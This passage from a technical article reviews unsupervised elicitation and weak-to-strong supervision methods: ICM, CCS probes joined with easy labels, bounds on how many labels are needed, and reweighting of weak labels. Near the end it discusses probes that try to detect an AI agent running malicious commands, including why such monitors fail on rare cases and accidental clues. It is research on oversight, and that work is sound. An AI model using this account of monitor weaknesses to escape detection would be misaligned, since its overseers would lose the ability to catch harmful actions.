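5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

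Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding a claim can lower the score even when its label is right. Suppose the new label has a probability of 0.9 and the other labels' probabilities don't change. With α = 50, U falls by 5.3. ICM would have a 59% chance of keeping the label at the first step, but only a 5% chance by the hundredth, when T is about 1.8. It therefore accepts later labels mainly when they make the others more predictable. When Wen and colleagues labelled 128 claims, the search took about two to four steps per claim, which suggests that many new labels made the others more predictable.

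### Starting values and fixed values

The simplest way to add real labels is to use them in step 1 in place of the random ones. The search may then overwrite these starting labels when it returns to those claims or repairs a contradiction. The alternative is to fix the real labels so that steps 2 and 4 cannot change them. Fixed labels still appear in the prompt whenever the model predicts another label.

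The logical rule can spread a fixed label to other claims. If someone fixes one maths solution as correct, every solution to that problem with a different answer must be wrong. Fixing a solution as wrong rules out much less, because any other answer could still be correct. In a comparison of two replies, labelling one version of the claim as true or false also determines the label of the other version.

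Fixed labels can still fail to determine the rest. For example, a rival labelling might be as orderly as the truth and slightly easier to predict, so that the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 under the rival and 0.90 under the truth. Over 1,000 free claims, the rival would score about 54 units of log-probability higher than the truth. A fixed label that contradicts the rival might have a probability of only 0.05 under it, which lowers its score by about 2.9 units relative to the truth. It would therefore take 19 such labels to cancel the rival's advantage over 1,000 free claims, but only two over 100.

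In this example, more unlabelled data makes the fixed labels less effective. Qiu and colleagues likewise warn that too many unlabelled questions can overwhelm the labelled ones. They suggest using similar numbers of each, although the ratio they give rests on a conjecture. Another remedy would be to give the fixed labels extra weight in the score.

Starting with weak labels for the whole dataset looks riskier than starting with a few. Wen and colleagues found that starting with a label on every claim, whether random or the model's own zero-shot answer, often trapped the search in a poor solution. Starting with no labels gave near-random results, because the model had too little context to understand the task. If a weak supervisor provided the starting labels, the model would judge each one in a prompt full of the supervisor's other labels, so the search could well get stuck on the pattern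 in those labels.

For large datasets, Wen and colleagues use a variant that starts with every claim labelled. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, relabels the remaining part, and resolves contradictions by keeping the most confident prediction. If the starting labels were weak labels instead of the model's own, the first round would be close to naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and later rounds would retrain on the student's labels. EleutherAI tried similar relabelling and found no consistent gain, but did not use a logical rule to correct the labels between rounds.

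### What changing the starting labels does

Wen and colleagues tested different starting labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They began the search with gold, random or entirely wrong labels, then put the final labels in a prompt and measured accuracy on new questions. Starting with random labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting with gold ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. A few wrong labels among the 2,560 training claims do limited damage, especially because the search can revisit them.

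One reason is that the first examples mostly show the model what kind of task it faces. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put randomly labelled examples into prompts, without any search, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompting with gold labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with 16 gold-labelled examples. Correct labels can matter in a prompt, but a search that keeps revising its examples can make up some of the difference by itself.

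Gold starting labels add little when the wanted concept is already salient and the search can find it from a random start. But the TruthfulQA test probably overstates how well ICM recovers from bad starts. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the test's logical rule uses the gold labels. Two answers to the same question count as consistent only if their predicted labels match when their gold labels match and differ when their gold labels differ. The gold labels therefore sort each question's answers into two groups, and the search only has to decide which group is true. If one answer is obviously false, the rule determines the labels of all the others.

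The test also had no planted rival concept. Canavan and colleagues added one to GSM8K by stating in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most elicitation methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they planted a change of verb tense instead, most methods lost less than 2 points. They didn't test ICM itself, only a related method that needs less compute, and they didn't vary that method's starting labels. If ICM has the same weakness, correct starting labels might matter much more on such data, because they could decide which of two coherent labellings the search reaches first.

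### ICM against weak human labels

On some tasks, ICM without labels does better than weak human labels. Wen and colleagues gave Llama 70B two blog posts at a time, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. They estimated human accuracy at 60% from 100 test pairs. ICM reached about 80%, matching gold labels, while prompting with the human labels did clearly worse. Those labels covered only 48 training pairs and were 53.8% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

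Some of ICM's apparent gain here may come from the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% on the same task without any examples and about 78% with gold labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suspect that prompt format is part of the reason. By their figures, the model needed very little elicitation, and the task mainly shows that poor human labels can be worse than none.

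The human labels for Alpaca were better, with one crowdworker judging each comparison. Fine-tuning on them gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ICM's labels. The test labels came from a majority vote of four people, so a method that avoids the quirks of individual crowdworkers has an advantage. The search needed the logical rule on this task, because without it the search almost always ended with the same label for every example.

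Neither experiment gave the human labels to ICM, so it is unknown whether they would have added anything or whether ICM would have overwritten them. A larger experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests where labels might help. They trained reward models on top of Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat training on 512 high-quality human labels by 6% on average, but training on 5,000 human labels beat ICM. On two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of maths, most of the reward models scored near chance while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so those labels evidently supplied something that ICM had not elicited.

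### When the concept isn't salient

ICM scored at chance on the poems about the sun, where only this kind of information is missing. A labelling based on the word "sun" might well be easy to predict from a few examples because the rule is simple. But the same is true of labellings based on rhyme or length, and nothing in the task directs the search to the one based on "sun".

Real labels could supply that direction. As starting values, they might help if the model worked out the rule before the search replaced them with labels based on its general taste in poetry. Fixed labels would stay in every prompt and keep counting against labellings that ignore the sun. A reader of Wen and colleagues' online post on ICM asked whether a few labels could take the method beyond what pretraining covers, but the discussion turned to calibration. No published experiment seems to have tested either version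 on the poems. Such an experiment would need a control that uses the same labels in a prompt without any search, because ICM would add nothing if ten labelled pairs were enough to teach the rule by themselves.

The closest test of fixed labels is in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), where Mahbub, Pei and Feng used ICM to predict how most people in each of 13 countries would answer survey questions. For the three countries where ICM did worst, they fixed four labels per country, one in each of four splits of the data. In each split, they found the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others, fixed that label to the real survey result, and ran ICM again. They then gave the resulting labels to a chat model as examples.

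For Nigeria, accuracy on unseen questions rose by more than 30 percentage points. It also rose substantially for Britain and modestly for Indonesia. The choice of question seemed to matter a great deal, since accuracy differed even when the number of fixed labels was the same.

| Country | Hardest label to predict in ICM | Lowest confidence in ordinary prompting | Random question |
|---|---|---|---|
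| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |

These gains are surprisingly large for one fixed label per search, and the labels may not have caused all of them. Countries picked for their low scores would tend to improve on a second run anyway, and the remaining ten countries showed no significant change. Mahbub and colleagues also used a single random seed setting for these searches. With a correct label fixed by the ordinary-confidence method, ICM's labels for Nigeria were 61% accurate, compared with 77% in the main experiment, which used no real labels. One correct label is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the search results probably vary a lot between runs. Repeating the search with several seeds and no fixed labels would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

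The fixed labels were also gold labels, taken from the survey results. The experiment did not test weak fixed labels or compare the method with prompting on the same few labels alone.

Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison, with a simpler method, in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*. They kept 16 gold examples in the prompt, had GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini label many more, and added examples from the tenth that the model labeled most confidently. This beat the 16 gold examples alone on every dataset but one, where it tied. Without the confidence filter, it did worse than the gold examples in 20 of 32 settings. On three tasks, the average gain shrank from 10.5% with 64 gold examples to 4.7% with 500.

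This shows that a model's own labels can add to a small gold set, provided something removes the bad ones. The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because Gu and colleagues used the best-performing number of added examples for each task. The basic method never revises a label or scores the whole set for coherence, so it is only indirect evidence about ICM. An iterative version, which used earlier labels to produce later ones, gained up to another 6.8%. It worked best when at least half of the new examples were chosen for variety. Choosing only examples similar to those already labelled made the prompt repetitive and biased later predictions.

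### How many labels identify the truth

Suppose a search, run many times, has produced a list of coherent labellings. One is correct, and the other m each differ from it on a fraction g of cases. Someone labels n random cases, and each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the case. We then choose the labelling that matches the most of these labels. How large must n be for the chance of choosing an incorrect labelling to be at most d?

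For a given rival, S is the number of labels that match the truth minus the number that match the rival. A label adds nothing to S where the truth and the rival agree, which happens with probability 1 − g. It adds 1 with probability g(1 − e) and subtracts 1 with probability ge. The rival can win only if S is zero or less.

For any number r between 0 and 1, rˢ is at least 1 whenever S is zero or less. The chance of that happening is therefore no larger than the average value of rˢ, which is

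(1 − g + g(1 − e)r + ge/r)ⁿ

This is smallest when r = √(e/(1 − e)), where it becomes

(1 − g(1 − 2√(e(1 − e))))ⁿ

With m rivals, the chance that at least one of them wins is at most m times this. Setting the result to d or less and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(m/d) / −ln(1 − g(1 − 2√(e(1 − e))))

With clean labels, e is 0 and the denominator reduces to −ln(1 − g), because a rival survives only if it matches every label. For 100 rivals and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these numbers.

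| Random label errors | Rivals differ from truth on 50% of cases | On 30% | On 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 22 | 73 |
| 10% | 35 | 60 | 187 |
| 20% | 73 | 123 | 377 |
| 30% | 179 | 300 | 907 |
| 40% | 749 | 1,251 | 3,759 |

The number of clean labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rivals. If the rivals differ on 30% of cases, increasing their number from 100 to 10,000 raises the requirement from 22 labels to 35. It is therefore less important to know how many coherent but false labellings a model contains. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes most of them less coherent than the truth, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out one answer.

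Label errors and how closely the rival labellings match the truth matter much more. The human labels in the gender experiment were wrong 46.2% of the time. By the formula, Wen and colleagues would need more than 5,000 labels with that error rate, even if the rivals differed from the truth on half of all cases, and they had 48. In the political statements that Canavan and colleagues used, factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. If the two labellings differ on about half of the statements, a dozen clean labels should usually be enough to tell them apart.

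Labelling cases where the candidates disagree is better still, since it raises g for the labelled cases. With only two candidates, one clean label on a disputed case is enough to choose between them. That is a good reason to ask about the labels that are hardest for ICM to predict, as Mahbub and colleagues did, if those are the cases where coherent labellings disagree.

The formula assumes that the search has already found the true labelling and we only need to recognise it, so it doesn't apply to the poems if no run produces the "sun" labelling. Qiu and colleagues prove an accuracy guarantee that doesn't need a list of candidates containing the truth, but it is much weaker. If the true answers take 100 bits to encode under the model, 1,000 correct labels guarantee only 36% accuracy with 95% confidence, and guaranteeing 90% takes about 41,000 labels. The guarantee is weaker because it has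 to allow for every possible set of answers, including many that differ only slightly from the truth.

### When the errors follow a rival

The calculation also assumes that label errors are random. If they instead follow one of the rivals, that rival can match more labels than the truth does, even if the labels are accurate overall. This happens when more than half of the labels are wrong on the cases where the rival and the truth disagree.

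Suppose a rival labeling differs from the truth on 120 of 1,000 cases, and the weak labels contain 100 errors, 90 of them on those 120 cases. The weak labels are 90% accurate, but the rival matches 960 of them, compared with 900 for the truth. With 10,000 labels from the same source, the rival's expected lead grows from 60 matches to 600.

Fixing such labels in ICM would make the problem worse, because the search could no longer revise them and would tend to extend their pattern to other cases. A high coherence score would not reveal this. Wen and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues both found that ICM's labels worked better as examples in a prompt than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy, probably because ICM's errors fit the model's existing understanding of the task, while random errors contradict it. But a supervisor's errors may also fit that understanding if pretraining has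 taught the model how such supervisors think.

A few labels from a different source can help when thousands from the original source can't. In the example above, a gold label on any of the 120 disputed cases would count against the rival. Only about one in eight randomly sampled cases is disputed, so gold labels are most useful where ICM's labels and the weak labels disagree. But if ICM's labelling also follows the supervisor's pattern, it will agree with the weak labels on the cases that need checking, and only gold labels on a random sample can expose the error.

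## Training on easy labels and unlabelled hard examples together

Gold labels may be impossible to get if the target task is too hard for people to judge, but people can often still label easier examples correctly. Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on easy examples and relying on it to do well on hard ones. A combined method also trains on the unlabelled hard examples with a consistency objective.

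### How far easy labels carry

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured what a model loses by training only on easy questions. For example, they trained on high-school science and tested on college science, or trained on maths problems with two or three steps and tested on problems with six to eleven. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

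SGR = (easy score − zero-shot score) / (hard score − zero-shot score)

All three scores are for hard test questions. The easy score comes from a model trained on easy questions, the hard score from one trained on hard questions with gold labels, and the zero-shot score from one with no training on the task. If these are 76%, 80% and 60% respectively, the SGR is 80%. Unlike the PGR, the SGR uses the strong model's zero-shot score as its baseline, so it measures only improvement over what the model can already do without training on the task.

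The supervision gap recovered (SGR) was usually between 70% and 100% on four question-answering datasets, with prompting, linear probes and fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the questions are. Easy data could work better than hard data when the hard labels were noisier or more expensive. But they also saw signs that performance may decline when the test questions are much harder than the training examples.

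Later work found a clearer decline. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten bands, using estimates of how hard each question is for language models. Generalisation fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The results differ partly because Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Shrivastava and colleagues also remark that training on easy data doesn't work very well if the easy and hard data differ enough.

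### One probe with two losses

Canavan and colleagues combine easy labels with CCS by training one linear probe on both kinds of data. The probe's loss is a weighted sum, which can be written as

L = (CCS loss on unlabelled hard examples) + λ × (cross-entropy on labelled easy examples)

The easy examples are statements that one number is larger than another. The hard examples come from the target task, such as judging whether a political statement is accurate. Adding other simple true-or-false datasets to the easy examples gave similar results in preliminary tests.

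Each kind of data is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. The unlabelled examples reveal which concepts are salient in the target task, but some of these have nothing to do with truth. The easy labels can rule out those unrelated concepts, but a probe trained only on number comparisons may learn something that doesn't apply to politics. The labels also determine which side of the probe means "true", which CCS alone does not.

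This works only if the wanted concept is salient in the unlabelled data. It isn't salient in Wen and colleagues' poems about the sun, and adding labels for number comparisons would not change that. The easy labels must also favour the wanted concept over rival concepts in a way that carries over to the hard examples. For that, the model must represent truth similarly in both sets, and the easy set must include examples where the rival concepts would give different labels from the wanted one.

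The weight λ sets how much the probe can give up on one set to do better on the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that a probe can follow only one of three features, with these made-up losses:

| Feature the probe follows | CCS loss on political statements | Loss on number comparisons | Total, λ = 0.05 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
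| Political leaning | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.40 |
| A rule that works only for numbers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The leaning probe performs at chance on number comparisons, for a loss of 0.69, and the number rule gives 0.5 for every political statement, for a loss of 0.25. The probe learns political leaning when λ is below about 0.12, the number rule when λ is above about 1.13, and correctness in between. If correctness were less salient in the political statements, with a CCS loss of 0.20, the probe would not learn it at any value of λ.

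Choosing λ is difficult without labels for the target task. Accuracy on held-out number comparisons would tend to favour a large λ, because the CCS term does nothing to improve it. The total loss is also unsuitable for comparing values of λ, since changing λ changes its scale. A better method would be to pick the λ that works best on a labelled task of intermediate difficulty that the probe hasn't trained on, such as judging simple sums in words. That λ might still be wrong for the target task. Canavan and colleagues do not report the weight they used.

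### What the easy labels may fail to exclude

A real probe can mix features, and no choice of λ fully solves this problem. Suppose a probe adds 3 to its log-odds of "true" for left-wing statements and subtracts 3 for right-wing ones. It also adds 2 for correct statements and subtracts 2 for incorrect ones. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so the probe classifies them all correctly, with 88% confidence. But it classifies every left-wing statement as true, because even an incorrect one gets log-odds of 3 − 2 = 1.

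The cross-entropy of this probe on the easy set is only 0.13, so the easy labels barely penalize it for using political leaning. If leaning is highly salient, the CCS loss may also be lower when the probe uses it. Easy labels can rule out a feature only if the feature varies across the examples and predicts the wrong answer about as often as the right one. Simple political claims from both sides, half of them false on each side, would meet this condition.

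Building such a set is easier when someone knows the rival feature. Canavan and colleagues did not allow this knowledge during training, because people may not notice the relevant features in a task beyond their ability. A broad set of easy examples from the target domain could cover some rivals by chance. Number comparisons cover very few, so these experiments are a hard test of the method.

### Weighting many probes by easy accuracy

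Another way to combine the data is to find many candidate probes without labels, then use the easy labels to decide how much weight each gets. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or components from principal component analysis (PCA). They applied PCA to the difference in activations between the "true" and "false" versions of each hard example, to find the directions in which these differences vary most.

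They scored each probe on the easy set by its ROC AUC (AUROC for short), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They then set the weights in proportion to

exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But if all the other probes score 0.5, the good one has only 30% of the total weight in an ensemble of 128, and 18% in an ensemble of 256. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 would concentrate more weight on the best probe, and raising it would spread the weight more evenly. The temperature therefore controls how strongly the easy labels affect the result, much as λ does in joint training.

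The formula also gives almost no weight to a probe with an AUROC of 0.1, although reversing its answers would make it as good as a probe at 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 has no effect, because it scales all the weights equally.

A PCA component's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary on the hard examples. Suppose the political leaning component has a spread of 10 and an easy AUROC of 0.5, while the correctness component has a spread of 2 and an easy AUROC of 0.8. The formula gives correctness 20 times the weight, so its weighted scores have four times the spread of those for political leaning. If correctness had an easy AUROC of only 0.6, it would get 2.7 times the weight, and political leaning would have more influence.

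Salience on the hard data and accuracy on the easy data therefore both affect the ensemble. When Canavan and colleagues removed the differences in spread on one of their maths tests, the results got worse. Unlike the mixed probe above, such an ensemble can reduce the influence of political leaning if PCA puts leaning and correctness in separate components. But PCA chooses components by variation, so it may not separate them.

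### The joint probe beside its two parts

Canavan and colleagues tested these methods on tasks with salient false cues, unbalanced training data and questions without a definite answer. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and took answers without letting the models reason first. The results below compare the joint probe with CCS and with a probe trained only on number comparisons.

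| Test | CCS alone | Easy labels alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements, correctness requested (8B) | Followed political leaning | Followed political leaning | Followed political leaning |
| Commands, 99% or 100% safe in training (8B) | AUROC at most 0.75 | AUROC 0.67 | AUROC at most 0.75 |
| Commands, 99% or 100% safe in training (70B) | AUROC at most 0.75 | AUROC 0.87 | AUROC at most 0.75 |
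| Maths mixed with political opinions (70B) | Relative confidence under 60% | Relative confidence under 60% | Relative confidence under 60% |

The 70-billion-parameter model's results on commands are the strongest evidence against joint training. Adding the CCS loss to the easy labels lowered AUROC by at least 0.12. With a large enough weight λ, the joint probe would have behaved like the probe trained on easy labels alone and could have scored about 0.87, but a user would have had no labels from the target task with which to find this out.

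### Salient false cues

In the maths test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. A professor's endorsement of a randomly chosen answer lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more salient to the model.

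A 10-point loss means a method depends on the cue quite a lot. The professor is right only half the time, so a method that always followed the professor would score 50%. If a method's accuracy falls from 85% without the cue to 75% with it, that is the drop we would expect if it followed the professor on about 29% of questions and ignored the remark on the rest.

The political statements come from LIAR, a dataset of fact-checked comments. Even when the prompt asked for correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for correctness. The failure of joint training fits the mixed-probe example, since a probe can fit number comparisons and still track politics, but the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause. The success of the PCA ensembles is only weak evidence for using easy labels, because Canavan and colleagues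 report it for the whole group, which includes ensembles weighted by agreement among the probes.

The advantage of PCA ensembles also didn't carry over to Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites. The prompts asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, and the rival feature was toxicity. For almost every method, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The one exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly labels examples and puts those labels into the next round's prompts. The combined methods therefore did worse on this task than a simpler method that doesn't use CCS and needs no existing labels.

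### Unbalanced training data

CCS in particular may struggle when most training claims are true. It subtracts the average activations to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", but this can then also remove the difference between true and false.

Suppose truth moves an activation by +1 in some direction and falsehood moves it by −1. If a fraction q of the claims are correct, the "Yes" versions average 2q − 1 in that direction. CCS subtracts this average, which puts correct claims at 2 − 2q and incorrect ones at −2q.

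| Share of correct claims | Correct claim after subtraction | Incorrect claim after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 |
| 100% | 0 | (none) |

When 99% of the claims are correct, almost all of them are so close to zero that a probe for truth cannot classify them confidently. A feature that splits the claims more evenly can then have a lower CCS loss.

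The GSM8K results only partly fit this account. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than on a balanced set. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, they did about as well as on the balanced set, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The calculation is symmetrical, so it predicts equal harm in both cases. Perhaps the incorrect solutions varied more in how wrong they looked to the model, which would leave some truth-related variation after the subtraction.

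The test with malicious commands is closer to a real use of elicitation, since serious misbehaviour should be rare. Each example is a sequence of ten steps in which an AI agent, usually GPT-4o mini, runs commands on a computer. In the malicious examples, the agent downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods were trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested on how well they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

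With balanced data, CCS on the smaller model reached about 0.75, better than the 0.67 from easy labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe the unsupervised methods' performance on balanced data as already low in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same research, and attribute this to salient features such as answer length. With the larger model and few or no malicious examples in training, the probe trained on easy labels alone did best. The imbalance doesn't affect that probe because its number comparisons stay the same when the mix of commands changes.

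An AUROC of 0.87 is still modest for finding rare events. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were malicious, each malicious one would, on average, rank as less suspicious than about 1,290 safe ones. The data also contain an accidental clue, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would score 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, higher than every method on the unbalanced data except easy labels on the larger model. Some of the reported scores may therefore reflect which model wrote the commands rather than whether they were malicious.

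Canavan and colleagues suggest reducing imbalance in the data by labelling it with a rough classifier and resampling. This may not help much when the cases of interest are rare. Suppose 1% of sequences are malicious and the classifier correctly labels 80% of malicious sequences and 80% of benign ones. It would flag 20.6% of all sequences, but only about 4% of those would be malicious. A training set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sequences would still be only about 2% malicious. Resampling also cannot help if the data contains no malicious examples.

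### Questions without a definite answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a useful method should give answers to them an intermediate score. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in scores that comes from within the maths examples:

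relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²]

G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on politics, and μ for their averages. The result is close to 100% when the maths scores vary widely and the politics scores are all near the maths average. It is 50% when the two sets have identical distributions.

No method that worked without labels for the target task reached a relative confidence of 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the maths and political scores have the same average, 60% means that the maths scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely separated maths from politics. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss with any yes-no property, including this one. Bootstrapped prompting treated all the liberal answers as correct. The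 PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels was less accurate on the maths.

A probe trained on gold labels, with a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did well on both measures, so the activations contained the information needed. But joint training doesn't teach the probe to score opinions near 0.5. Every number comparison is clearly true or false, and the CCS confidence term rewards extreme scores for all the hard examples, including the opinions. Adding easy questions that have no definite answer, with a target of 0.5, might help. But the CCS term would still reward extreme scores for every opinion in the target data, so λ would have to be large enough to outweigh it.

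### Missing comparisons with weak-label training

The tests include neither fine-tuning nor any weak-to-strong method, so they don't show whether joint training works better than training on weak labels. Canavan and colleagues chose probes partly to compare the combined methods directly with unsupervised probes. Fine-tuning can elicit more than a probe, as it did in the original weak-to-strong experiments. A joint probe could therefore outperform CCS and still do worse than a model fine-tuned on weak labels.

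Canavan and colleagues assume correct labels on an easy task and none on the hard one, while naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning uses imperfect labels on the hard task itself. Weak labels for LIAR might have separated correctness from political leaning better than labelled number comparisons could, provided the supervisor's errors didn't correlate with political leaning. Comparing the approaches would require fine-tuning the same model on weak labels for these tasks and testing it on the same examples, ideally alongside a joint method that also uses fine-tuning.

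## Using the strong model's consistency to reweight or correct weak labels

When weak labels exist for the hard task itself, we can use the strong model to help decide which to trust. The auxiliary confidence loss does this indirectly, through the student's current prediction on each example. Other methods explicitly compare each weak label with the one implied by the strong model's activations or answers, then give the label less weight or replace it with a corrected probability. The highest reported scores for such methods come from the automated-researcher project, in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels.

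### The automated search

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The training data came from two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set also included comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check that a method worked on unfamiliar data. Two further tasks, judging maths solutions and computer programs, tested whether the resulting methods transferred.

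Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: naive fine-tuning, training only on labels where the supervisor was confident, label-free elicitation based on the student's zero-shot answers, and critic training. In critic training, reinforcement learning teaches the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. The best of the four methods reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, running their own experiments and sharing findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

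Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. The project's technical report describes five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. It does not give the method for the run that reached 0.97.

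### Reweighting by agreement with a CCS probe

The method that scored 0.93 uses the strong model's consistency twice, once to choose training examples and once to adjust the trained model.

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders and record its activations. "A is better" and "B is better" play the part of a statement and its negation. Fit a CCS probe on each layer and keep the one with the lowest loss.
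2. Give the probe whichever sign agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Weight each example. If probe and weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number ε.
4. Draw a training sample according to these weights and fine-tune the student on it for one pass, with the weak labels as targets.
5. Adjust the student further so that its answers stay confident and symmetric when the replies swap places.
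6. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the resulting models' predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Weak labels can determine the sign in step 2 even when many of them are wrong. Suppose the probe, with the correct sign, is right on 70% of comparisons, the weak labels are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The probe and the labels then agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of examples. With 1,000 examples, choosing the sign that matches the majority of the labels is correct about 99% of the time.

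Step 3 reweights examples but never changes their labels. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and an ε of 0.1, an example gets a weight of 0.9 if the two sources agree and 0.06 if they don't, so disagreements have little effect on training. In the example above, both sources are right on 42% of comparisons and both are wrong on 12%, so the labels they agree on are 78% accurate. The 78% figure assumes that their errors are independent. If the weak label were wrong every time the probe was, the two would agree on 90% of comparisons, but only 67% of those labels would be correct.

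Step 5 uses an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trial and error, without computing gradients. It adds a random change to a small set of trainable weights, subtracts the same change from another copy, and moves towards whichever version scores better on 200 unlabelled training examples. Let p be the probability that the first-listed reply is better, and p′ the same probability after the replies swap places. The score for one comparison is

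(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

| p | p′ | Symmetry | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a model that prefers whatever comes first, and the score rightly penalises it. But like the CCS loss, the score doesn't distinguish right answers from reversed ones (the first two rows), and a model that always preferred the longer reply could also get a perfect score. Since step 5 uses no labels, the weak labels affect it only through the model from step 4. If that model has learned the wrong rule, step 5 can make it apply the rule more consistently.

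### Treating the weak label as a noisy reading

The other method, which scored 0.78, replaces each weak label with a probability. It prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better reply, using several prompt templates and both orders of the replies, and turns the answers into a prior probability. It then estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong and applies Bayes' rule.

Take a claim that the strong model considers true with probability 0.8, and a weak supervisor who says "true" for 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The supervisor labels this claim "false". That happens for 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so

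P(true | "false") = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 = 2/3

The label lowers the probability but doesn't overturn the strong model's answer. A more reliable supervisor would have more influence.

| Supervisor says "true" for | Probability of "true" after the label "false" | After the label "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of true claims, 50% of false ones | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% of true claims, 40% of false ones | 0.67 | 0.88 |
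| 80% of true claims, 20% of false ones | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% of true claims, 10% of false ones | 0.31 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the label carries no information, so the prior stays at 0.8. In the second row, the supervisor's label determines the answer only when the prior is between about 0.36 and 0.67.

The method has to estimate the supervisor's error rates without gold labels. Suppose the supervisor says "true" for 64% of the claims to which the strong model gives a probability of 0.8, and for 46% of those to which it gives 0.2. Let a be the rate of "true" labels on true claims and b the rate on false ones. If the strong model's probabilities are accurate, then

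0.8a + 0.2b = 0.64 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.46

which gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

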